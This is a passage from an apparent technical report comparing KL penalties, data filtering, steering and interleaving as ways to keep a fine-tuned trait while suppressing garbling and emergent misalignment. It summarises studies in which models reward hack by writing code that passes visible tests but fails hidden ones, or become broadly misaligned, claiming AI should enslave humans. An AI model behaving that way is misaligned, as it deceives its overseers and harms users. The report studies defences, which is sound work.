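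Even an imperfect judge can remove most visible garbling. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 answers are garbled, and the judge catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the readable ones. The filtered set has 7,600 readable answers and 100 garbled ones, so the garbled share falls from 20% to 1.3%. The wrong rejections matter more if they are mainly the most sarcastic answers, which a judge could mistake for rambling. This is another reason to measure the trait again after filtering.

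The usual coherence judge ignores factual errors, so the developer needs a third score, for accuracy. This score can come from a judge with access to reliable sources or from the agreement check.

Judging whole answers also wastes good training data when the problem is confined to a few words. *TAME* (2026) scores individual words by their contribution to emergent misalignment and masks those with the highest scores. A Llama student trained on flawed medical answers gave misaligned responses 8.6% of the time. Masking 40% of the training signal at random left the rate at 8.0%, but masking the 40% with the highest scores lowered it to 0.4%. Coherence, scored separately, rose from 73.8 to 87.4, close to the base model's 87.9. For a Qwen student, the misalignment rate was 4.5% with full training, 6.4% with random masking and 0.1% with targeted masking.

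This filter could remove a consistent side effect because its score measured the unwanted behaviour directly. A filter based on a drop in loss would have kept that side effect as something to learn. The mask mostly harmed the words it targeted and did little harm to the medical content.

A developer can use answer-level and token-level filters together. The judge will probably keep a 300-token answer with one stray token, because the answer is still readable. Discarding it would also waste 299 good tokens. The developer can find the stray token by its persistently high loss under a reference model trained on other answers. Masking that token stops the student from learning to produce it there, while the student still learns sarcasm from the rest of the answer.

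## What a KL penalty toward the base model shrinks

A KL penalty requires only the base model, whereas filtering by a drop in loss requires a reference model that has learned the trait. At each token of the training answers, the penalty adds to the loss w times the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the base model's. Staying close to the base model should limit garbling because the base model writes readable text, but it can also weaken the trait, which the base model seldom shows.

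The balance between these effects depends on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. In the idealised calculations below, each answer is either ordinary, sarcastic or garbled, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

### KL(base‖model) blends the data with the base model

Let dᵢ be the share of training answers of kind i, bᵢ the base model's probability of that kind, and pᵢ the student's. Training minimises

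−Σ dᵢ log pᵢ + w Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ/pᵢ)

The part that depends on the student is −Σ (dᵢ + wbᵢ) log pᵢ, which is cross-entropy on a blend of the data and the base model's own output. It is lowest at

pᵢ = (dᵢ + wbᵢ)/(1 + w)

In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) used this result to adapt speech recognisers to small amounts of new data. They showed that adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the target distribution in ordinary training.

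Subtracting bᵢ from both sides gives the change from the base model:

pᵢ − bᵢ = (dᵢ − bᵢ)/(1 + w)

The penalty divides every change from the base model by 1 + w, so it shrinks the trait and the corruption by the same factor. Suppose the base model's answers are 95% ordinary and 5% sarcastic, with almost none garbled, and the training data is 10% ordinary, 70% sarcastic and 20% garbled. With w = 1, the student's answers are 52.5% ordinary, 37.5% sarcastic and 10% garbled, so the penalty has halved the increases in both sarcasm and garbling.

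A more sarcastic dataset cannot fully make up the loss. Even if every training answer were sarcastic, this student would be sarcastic only 52.5% of the time. Greedy decoding can make the loss total. If a single token decides whether an answer is sarcastic, a student trained without the penalty is sarcastic every time, because sarcasm is its most probable choice. Once w exceeds 2/3, an ordinary answer becomes more probable, and the student is never sarcastic.

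The formula applies to each token, so in longer text the share of whole answers affected can change by a different amount. Suppose plain fine-tuning gives every token a 1% chance of being stray, and the penalty halves that chance. The share of 200-token answers with at least one stray token falls only from 87% to 63%. If the opening word decides whether an answer is sarcastic, the same penalty removes half the gain in sarcasm. It would therefore reduce the trait more than the number of flawed answers, although flawed answers would contain fewer stray tokens on average.

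### KL(model‖base) penalises what the base model finds improbable

With the distributions reversed, the penalty is w Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/bᵢ). Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero, while the probabilities still sum to 1, gives

dᵢ/pᵢ = w log(pᵢ/bᵢ) + c

where c is the same for every kind of answer. This equation needs a numerical solution, but the logarithm shows what to expect. If the base model garbles one answer in a million, log(pᵢ/bᵢ) is 9.9 nats when the student garbles 2% of its answers. For sarcasm, which starts at 5%, it is only 1.8 nats when the student reaches 30%. The penalty therefore opposes garbling much more strongly.

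The next table shows the solutions for both cases with w = 1 and the same training data. In its last two rows, the base model's probabilities for sarcasm and garbling are swapped, so sarcasm starts at one in a million and garbling at 5%.

| Base model | Penalty | Ordinary | Sarcastic | Garbled | Trait kept | Corruption kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely garbles | None | 10% | 70% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
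| Rarely garbles | KL(base‖model) | 52.5% | 37.5% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Rarely garbles | KL(model‖base) | 67.6% | 30.5% | 1.9% | 39% | 10% |
| Rarely sarcastic | KL(base‖model) | 52.5% | 35% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Rarely sarcastic | KL(model‖base) | 79.3% | 6.2% | 14.5% | 9% | 64% |

With the original base model, a KL(model‖base) penalty shrinks the noise more than the trait. If the base model's probabilities for the trait and the noise are swapped, the penalty removes most of the trait and keeps most of the noise. This could plausibly happen if a developer wants answers in an invented dialect that the base model never writes, while the corruption consists of repetition or false dates, which the base model writes fairly often.

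Neither penalty accounts for whether the training examples agree with one another. If the garbled 20% is split among a thousand different stray tokens instead of one, and the base model's one-in-a-million probability is split in the same proportions, the student's total rate of garbling is unchanged. Lower temperatures, weight penalties and loss-drop scores can all exploit the fact that scattered errors have little in common, but a KL penalty uses only the base model's probability for each output.

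The strength of the penalty matters as much as its direction. The next table returns to the base model that rarely garbles.

| w | Trait and corruption kept, KL(base‖model) | Trait kept, KL(model‖base) | Corruption kept, KL(model‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% each | 102% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 77% each | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% each | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% each | 18% | 4% |

At w = 0.1, a KL(model‖base) penalty removes almost half the garbling, while sarcasm rises slightly because it takes up some of the probability that garbling loses. Stronger penalties remove more garbling but also much more sarcasm.

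Early stopping could do better than the penalty in this example. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts the raw score of each kind of answer directly, so each score rises at the rate dᵢ − pᵢ. When sarcasm reaches 30.5%, garbling has risen only to about 0.0003%, compared with 1.9% under the penalty with w = 1. Real networks share weights between outputs, so garbling may rise much sooner. The penalty has the advantage of not depending on stopping at the right moment.

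### What each direction protects

The two directions of the KL penalty suit different aims. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that KL(model‖base) measures whether the student produces outputs that are unlikely under the base model, but allows the student to lose some of the base model's behaviour. KL(base‖model) measures whether the student still does what the base model was likely to do. A developer worried about new garbling would therefore choose KL(model‖base), and one worried about lost abilities would choose KL(base‖model).

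Experiments that compare the two KL directions mostly test the model's abilities. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added each penalty to its training loss at several strengths. KL(base‖model) consistently improved accuracy on two sets of medical questions and on MMLU. The paper attributes this to preserving the breadth of the base model's output. These accuracy tests don't show which direction better prevents garbled answers.

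Using KL(student‖teacher) as the loss can also slow the learning of anything the student seldom produces. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to match a teacher, using KL divergence as the main loss rather than as a penalty toward the base model. On news facts the student did not know beforehand, accuracy was 38% with KL(teacher‖student) and 11% with KL(student‖teacher). On a tool-use task where the student started at 34.0%, the scores were 66.3% and 55.7%, respectively. KL(student‖teacher) weights each mismatch by the student's probability, so it gives little weight to a fact the student almost never produces.

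The KL divergence can also be taken in either order when the reference is a uniform distribution over all outputs instead of a base model. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) explains that putting the uniform distribution first gives label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability onto every wrong class. Reversing the order gives a confidence penalty, which *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) writes as a reward for entropy. Both would push a language model toward random tokens, so the base model is a much better reference for keeping text readable.

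### How it differs from a weight penalty

Near the base model, the two directions of KL behave alike. Let Δ be a small change in the weights. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) derives the standard approximation by expanding the log-probabilities in powers of Δ. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

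The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly each direction of weight change alters the output probabilities. If the raw scores depend linearly on the weights, the cross-entropy on the same prompts has the same curvature. It is then approximately

−gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀFΔ

plus a constant, where g is the average direction in which the examples push the weights. The table compares the resulting changes. In its last column, f is the eigenvalue of F for a particular direction.

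| Added penalty | Condition at the minimum | Fraction of the plain change kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | FΔ = g | 1 |
| KL toward the base model, strength w | (1 + w)FΔ = g | 1/(1 + w) in every direction |
| Distance from the base weights, strength r | (F + rI)Δ = g | f/(f + r) |

A weight penalty therefore shrinks directions with weak support in the training data more than those with strong support, while a KL penalty on the training prompts shrinks them all by the same proportion. In the earlier example with r = 10, the weight penalty kept 99% of a feature shared by 1,000 examples but only 9% of one found in a single example. A KL penalty with w = 0.5 would keep 67% of both. If a trait differs from its corruption only in how much support it has, the weight penalty is the better choice.

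*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies the same approximation to steering vectors. It notes that F weights changes in the raw scores by the base model's probabilities, and that the approximation holds only locally. For the stray token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the earlier example, the quadratic formula gives a penalty of only 0.001 nats, while the exact values are 0.009 for KL(base‖model) and 0.036 for KL(model‖base). The equal shrinkage therefore applies to small changes in probability. Once fine-tuning makes a very rare token much more common, the two directions of KL give different penalties, and KL(model‖base) can become selective.

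### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence so far on how KL penalties affect both a trait and coherence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

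Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the intent the answers seem to show. In this report's terms, insecure code is the trait, and the broad misalignment is a consistent side effect rather than corruption.

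Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The evidence on early stopping conflicts. Betley and colleagues doubted it would work because misalignment and coding performance developed so closely together, but Schreiber and Goldstein used it to avoid misaligned attitudes in most of their insecure-code runs.

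### KL in the Kaczér experiments

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a developer can keep the narrow behaviour and prevent the broad one. They used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, compared the fine-tuned model with the base model on the training data.

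Each student answered held-out questions from its own domain and 24 general prompts. A judge model applied the usual cut-offs for misaligned answers and counted an answer as incoherent if its coherence score was below 50. The table gives results in the training domain, where misaligned answers are the trait. The base model's rates were at most 3.0% for misaligned answers and 0.9% for incoherent ones. The "kept" columns show changes from those rates.

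| Domain | Misaligned, plain | Misaligned, KL | Trait kept | Incoherent, plain | Incoherent, KL | Incoherence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.6% | 25.7% | 47% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Legal | 22.7% | 8.7% | 38% | 31.9% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Medical | 51.7% | 35.8% | 69% | 32.1% | 3.5% | 11% |
| Security | 16.8% | 6.6% | 31% | 43.7% | 2.9% | 6% |

In all four domains, the KL penalty removed more of the added incoherence than of the trait, keeping 6–12% of the incoherence and 31–69% of the trait. It also removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, misaligned answers in the training domain fell to 24–59% of their rate under plain fine-tuning, and incoherent answers fell to 0–19% of theirs.

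Part of this difference comes from how the percentages were calculated. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned, so some harmful answers from plain fine-tuning were counted as incoherent instead. If both rates are shares of all answers, the penalty kept only 17% to 49% of the trait among coherent answers. The gap also narrows in log-odds, where the penalty kept 68% of the trait and 22% of the incoherence for code, 89% and 64% for medicine, and 55% and 41% for security. The legal domain has no log-odds figure because the base model's rates were zero. The penalty still looks selective by either measure, but less so.

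The incoherence may also have been partly a product of the trait. Nobody deliberately added garbled text to these datasets. Kaczér and colleagues attribute the incoherence to the fine-tuning data, and their controls suggest that the harmful content mattered. Students trained on good advice in the same three domains were incoherent in at most 0.6% of in-domain answers, compared with 32% to 44% for students trained on harmful advice. The judge may have scored some harmful advice as confused, or the students may have struggled to write it clearly. In either case, weakening the trait would itself have improved the coherence score. In the code dataset, however, secure and insecure code led to almost the same in-domain incoherence (10.9% and 10.6%).

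Kaczér and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. The table gives the range across the four domains.

| Penalty strength | Trait kept | In-domain incoherence kept | Broad misalignment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97–103% | 78–91% | 25–93% |
| 0.03 | 86–102% | 36–74% | 12–73% |
| 0.1 | 31–69% | 6–14% | 7–11% |
| 0.3 | 3–12% | 0–1% | About 0% |
| 1 | 0–6% | 0–1% | About 0% |

They chose a penalty strength of 0.1 to remove over 90% of the broad misalignment. A developer who cared mainly about the trait and coherence might prefer 0.03, which on average removed about 40% of the added incoherence but 7% of the trait. The useful range is narrow, since 0.3 removed nearly everything the student had learned.

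The results at 0.03 resemble the idealised solution for a weak KL(model‖base) penalty, which reduces corruption before it reduces the trait, but Kaczér and colleagues do not specify which direction they used. The theory also does not accurately predict how much of the trait remains at a given penalty strength. At w = 0.1 in the sarcasm example, KL(base‖model) should keep 91% of the trait and KL(model‖base) should keep all of it, yet the measured figure was at most 69%. Changes accumulate over many tokens in a real answer, and one epoch of training may end well before the minimum, so a developer has to find the right strength by experiment.

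Each result came from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the paper gives two trait rates for the legal domain at a penalty strength of 0.1, 8.7% and 9.2%. The fall in incoherence is much larger than the gap between those rates and appears in every domain. But the experiments did not include the stricter comparison with a plain student stopped early at the same trait strength.

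*BLOCK-EM* independently tested KL penalties on Llama 3.1 8B in six domains. Its own method identifies 20 internal features that can both cause and reverse misalignment, and penalises them only when they move in the misaligned direction. At one penalty strength, this removed 93% of the broad misalignment and reduced the narrow behaviour by 4%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually reduced the narrow behaviour more. Restraining only the features behind a known side effect can therefore preserve more of the trait than restraining every output. The judge in these experiments counted obviously sarcastic answers as incoherent, so a developer training for sarcasm would need a different judge.

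### The other defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared KL with four other defences:

- A feature-distance penalty limits how far the student's activations move from the base model's, at every fifth layer.
- Preventive steering adds a vector for evil behaviour during training and removes it afterwards, so the weights have less need to learn the behaviour.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant" and omits this instruction during testing.
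- Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless questions and answers into the training data. The selective version picks answers that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, then drops refusals, which had made students less coherent.

The next table averages the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four domains. Both interleaving rows use 5% extra data.

| Training | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, in domain | Incoherent, in domain |
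|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Selective interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 29.7% |

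Kaczér and colleagues recommend selective interleaving because it prevents most of the broad misalignment and preserves the narrow behaviour, but it left incoherence in the training domain unchanged. The added examples show the student how to behave on other questions, and they don't discourage flawed answers to questions like those in the fine-tuning data. The KL penalty was more useful for a developer whose main problem is incoherence alongside the trait. Inoculation prompting also did fairly well here, keeping 97% of the trait and 62% of the in-domain incoherence.

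The effect of preventive steering depends on how closely its vector matches the trait. It kept 99% of the insecure-code behaviour but only 17% of the harmful legal advice, which probably lies closer to the evil vector. The steering strength also needs to be chosen carefully, because at the lowest setting 55% of the code student's general answers were incoherent, compared with 19% after plain fine-tuning.

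Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering can cause unintended changes in behaviour. They steered three models while training them on data that taught made-up facts. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and at the highest steering strength the models still made up facts in at least 70% of cases. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's rate of complying with harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. When the trait was flattery, the direction of the change differed between safety benchmarks. These results also come from single runs.

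General questions can make interleaving and inoculation look safer than they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. After inoculation prompting, prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a variant that uses a learned token. Kaczér and colleagues asked their student models eight general questions, each in three formats, following Betley and colleagues, whose variants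 include a Python string. Kaczér and colleagues' figures for code therefore already reflect a cue of this kind. The formats don't resemble legal, medical or security advice, so the figures for those domains may still understate how much misalignment remained after any of the defences.

### Tasks that contradict the base model

Kaczér and colleagues also tested tasks with no harmful content. In one, the students simplified arithmetic expressions in which the operators had new meanings. For example, if plus and times are swapped, 4 + 2 equals 8. In another, they answered questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by quoting from a passage. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

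| Task | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with their usual meanings | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Plus and times exchanged | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Harder exchange | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four operators changed | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the new operators but did not hinder it on the Faroese task, although the base model scored zero on both. A model can score zero on two tasks while giving their correct answers very different probabilities. The base model gives nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, which the new rule directly contradicts. In the Faroese task, the answer is already in the passage, so the base model may give the right words a reasonable probability even if its full answer never matches exactly. This explanation is plausible,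 but the experiment did not measure those probabilities.

The complete failure on the operators is more severe than the idealised formulas predict. At w = 0.1, KL(base‖model) would leave a consistently new token with at least 91% probability. KL(model‖base) would leave it with about 69% if the base model had given it a probability of one in a million. Errors across several steps would lower the share of correct answers, but not necessarily to zero. Even without a penalty, the students solved only 30% to 38% of the changed problems, so they were still far from the minimum of the loss. The penalty may have slowed their training further.

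The three-point gain in Faroese is less certain than the failure on arithmetic. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese experiment five times for plain fine-tuning, inoculation prompting and preventive steering, but not for the KL penalty. The plain runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which suggests that chance alone would seldom produce a gain this large if KL runs vary similarly.

In reinforcement learning, performance fell more gradually as the KL penalty grew stronger. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to reason through school mathematics problems, with three random seeds per setting. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% at a penalty strength of 0.1 and 78.3% at 0.3, but only 61.3% at 1, below the starting point. The base model could already solve most of the problems, so a weak penalty left room to improve.

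### When to expect separation, a trade or a block

A developer can estimate which outcome is likely by measuring the base model's loss on the trait and on the corruption. In the earlier invented example, the base model's losses were 2 nats for a false date, 5 for a sarcastic word and 9 for a garbled token. If the student raises each to a probability of 20%, the logarithm in the KL(model‖base) penalty is 0.4, 3.4 and 7.4 nats, respectively. The penalty would discourage the garbled token more than sarcasm, but it would discourage the false date least.

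| Condition | Likely effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| The base model finds the trait plausible and the corruption very improbable, and the developer uses a weak KL(model‖base) penalty | Separates them: most of the trait survives and much of the corruption goes |
| The base model finds both about equally improbable, or the developer uses KL(base‖model) | Trades trait strength for coherence at about the same rate |
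| The trait contradicts what the base model is nearly certain of, or the penalty is strong | Blocks the trait |
| The base model already produces the corruption more readily than the trait | Weakens the trait and keeps much of the corruption |

One dataset can meet several of these conditions. Most chat models assign sarcasm a reasonable probability, so a weak penalty might preserve it while suppressing strings of random characters. The same penalty would do little about false dates or repetition. If the developer also wanted the assistant to use invented insults, the penalty could suppress them along with the random characters, because the base model would assign both almost equally low probabilities.

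## Where and when to apply the KL penalty

The penalties discussed so far have a constant strength and compare the student with the base model on the training prompts. A developer can also apply the penalty to other prompts, or only during part of training. These choices matter most for consistent side effects, which the methods that favour shared patterns cannot remove.

### Side effects as consistent as the trait

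A consistent side effect can be present in the training data, or it can appear only on prompts the data doesn't cover. In the first case, every sarcastic answer might also insult the user. In the second, the developer might want sarcasm only about politics, and every training question might be about politics. The data may then be flawless, yet the student may become sarcastic with someone who is upset. In both cases the training loss doesn't favour the result the developer wants, so the missing information has to come from another source.

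A small model shows why the usual restraints fail in the second case. Suppose training can change the student in two ways. A general change of size a alters its behaviour on every prompt by a. A local change of size b alters only its answers about politics, and only by b/2, because the student has to recognise the topic first. Sarcasm about politics then rises by a + b/2, and sarcasm elsewhere rises by a. With squared loss, training minimises

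½(1 − a − b/2)²

The gradient on a is always twice the gradient on b, so b stays at half of a. Sarcasm about politics rises by 1.25a, and sarcasm about everything else rises by 80% as much. Early stopping, a weight penalty and a KL penalty on the training prompts all leave this ratio at 80%, so they reduce sarcasm about other topics only by also reducing it about politics.

Real models behave much like this. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user on one subject, then measured the same behaviour on other subjects. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, LoRA rank, number of epochs and amount of data. If p is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and q is the rate in another domain, the results followed

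Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For each of 14 pairs of domains, a single line explained about 90% or more of the variation across all five models.

When training changed only the first three layers, the slope for unsafe advice from medical to do-it-yourself questions was about 0.63. With that slope and an invented α of −0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice in 90% of its medical answers also gives it in 50% of its do-it-yourself answers. Training the model less, until the medical rate is 50%, lowers the do-it-yourself rate to 21%. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay or the LoRA rank moved the slope by at most 0.13.

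This fits the failure of the 29 learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried. Early stopping can still be worthwhile if the spread is rare until the trait is strong, as it was in many of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs.

Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, the slope from medicine to do-it-yourself fell to 0.37. For Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training the full model in all ten pairs of domains, with a median difference of 0.28. At the same rate of unsafe advice in the training domain, less of it spread to other domains, provided the model had learned the behaviour well. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. They excluded any evaluation in which 25% or more of the answers were incoherent or repetitive,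 so the slopes provide little evidence about garbling.

### Penalising change on other prompts

A more direct remedy is to apply the KL penalty to prompts outside the target domain. The loss on the training data still rewards sarcasm about politics, and the penalty opposes any change in how the student answers everything else. In the small model, with the quadratic approximation to KL, training minimises

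½(1 − a − b/2)² + (k/2)a² + (r/2)(a² + b²)

where k is the strength of the new penalty and r is the strength of a weight penalty. The table uses r = 0.05 except in the second row, where r = 1.25.

| Restraint | Trait in the target domain | Spread to other prompts | Spread as a share of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak weight penalty only | 96% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong weight penalty | 50% | 40% | 80% |
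| KL on the training prompts, strength 1 | 49% | 39% | 80% |
| KL on other prompts, k = 1 | 86% | 14% | 16% |
| KL on other prompts, k = 10 | 84% | 2% | 2% |

The penalty on other prompts closes off the general change, so the student has to use the local one.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with system prompts instead of subjects. They trained two models under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". One dataset taught the models to mention goblins in every answer. The other taught reward hacking, here meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They added a KL(base‖student) penalty, computed on prompts with no system message. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared under the training prompt and, on average, under other system prompts.

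| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, plain | Training prompt, KL | Other prompts, plain | Other prompts, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The model fully retained the trained behaviour, and most of the spread disappeared, even under system prompts the penalty didn't cover. But this penalty is unsuitable for a developer who wants sarcasm under every system prompt, because it would make the sarcasm depend on one particular sentence.

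The developer can apply the penalty without computing a KL divergence by mixing answers sampled from the base model into the training data. Cross-entropy on these answers equals KL(base‖student) plus a constant, so training on them penalises that divergence. Zhao and colleagues found that this worked about as well.

Kaczér and colleagues tested a version of this that can be compared with a KL penalty on the training data. They had the original model answer harmless prompts and added these answers to the harmful training data as 5% extra. The table averages the results over their four domains.

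| Training | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, in domain | Incoherent, general | Incoherent, in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 29.6% |
| KL on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Base model's answers to other prompts | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

The added answers reduced broad misalignment almost as much as the KL penalty did, and they fully preserved the trait. Like the other kinds of interleaving, they barely reduced incoherence in the training domain. A developer whose sarcastic assistant gives incoherent answers about politics would therefore gain little from a penalty on other prompts, and would need to clean the data or accept some loss of the trait.

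In reinforcement learning, the choice of prompts for the KL penalty may also affect how much of a useful skill the model keeps. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a faulty grader that accepted any test function the model wrote. They compared a KL penalty on the training prompt with one on the default prompt, both at a strength of 0.05. The results were measured with the system prompt used in training.

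| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL on the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL on the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking. The penalty on the default prompt seems to have kept more of the improvement in coding, but standard deviations between runs were as large as 6.3 points, so the difference is uncertain. That penalty also stopped hacking under the training prompt, although it had preserved hacking there in supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that supervised examples teach the hack directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first find it by chance, which the penalty makes less likely.

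### Choosing the other prompts

A penalty on other prompts is most useful where the side effect is likely to appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or harmful advice and tested them on 822 varied prompts from real users. Before training, they measured the distance between the base model's activations on each prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. The trained models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the untrained models.

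The format of a prompt also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The advice format, which resembles the test questions, produced much more broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the base model's activations on a prompt could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

These results suggest choosing prompts outside the target domain that the base model represents as similar to the training prompts. If the target behaviour is sarcasm about politics, questions about history or the news would probably be more useful than translation requests. But prompts too close to politics could weaken the intended sarcasm. The developer should also vary the format of the prompts, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when a prompt resembled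 the training data.

A KL penalty on prompts outside the intended topic cannot separate two behaviours that always occur together in the training data. If every sarcastic answer about politics contains an insult, a penalty on cooking questions may stop both the sarcasm and the insults from spreading to cooking, but the assistant will still insult people who ask about politics. To separate the two, the developer needs some sarcastic answers without insults, or a measure that responds only to the insults.

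### Why the narrow solution is unstable

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) studies why models fine-tuned on misbehaviour in one domain misbehave broadly. Adding a KL penalty on prompts outside the harmful domain kept the misbehaviour within it, so a narrow solution exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. They also found that the defence is fragile, because misalignment became general again after minimal further training without the penalty.

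The small model behaves the same way. With k = 10, the weights end up 1.9 times as far from their starting point as they do with only the weak weight penalty, because the student has to make a large local change instead of a small general one. If the developer then removes the KL penalty and continues training, the smaller, general change is again enough to reduce the loss, so the weights drift back to the solution in the first row of the table, where 77% of the full change spreads to other prompts.

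A developer who uses this method should therefore keep the penalty on until training ends. If someone later fine-tunes the model on similar data without the penalty, even a few more steps could restore the side effect, so the developer should repeat the tests on other prompts after any further training.

### A penalty that fades

Yanagisawa and colleagues took the opposite approach to timing with liminal training, which adds the penalty λ·KL(base‖student) on the training data. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. The method targets subliminal learning, so the unwanted effect was a preference for an animal and the wanted effect was skill at school mathematics.

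In the reasoning experiments, a teacher model was given a system prompt to love an animal and then wrote solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers removed solutions that mentioned the animal or had wrong answers. The table gives the average change from the base model, in percentage points, for the probability of naming the animal and for mathematics accuracy.

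| Student | Animal, plain | Animal, liminal | Mathematics, plain | Mathematics, liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | +3.32 | +0.85 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Gemma accounts for most of the average. In the other four models, the preference hardly transferred even without the penalty, so there was little to prevent. In Gemma, liminal training left almost a third of the effect. For example, the probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with plain fine-tuning, but only to 23% with liminal training.

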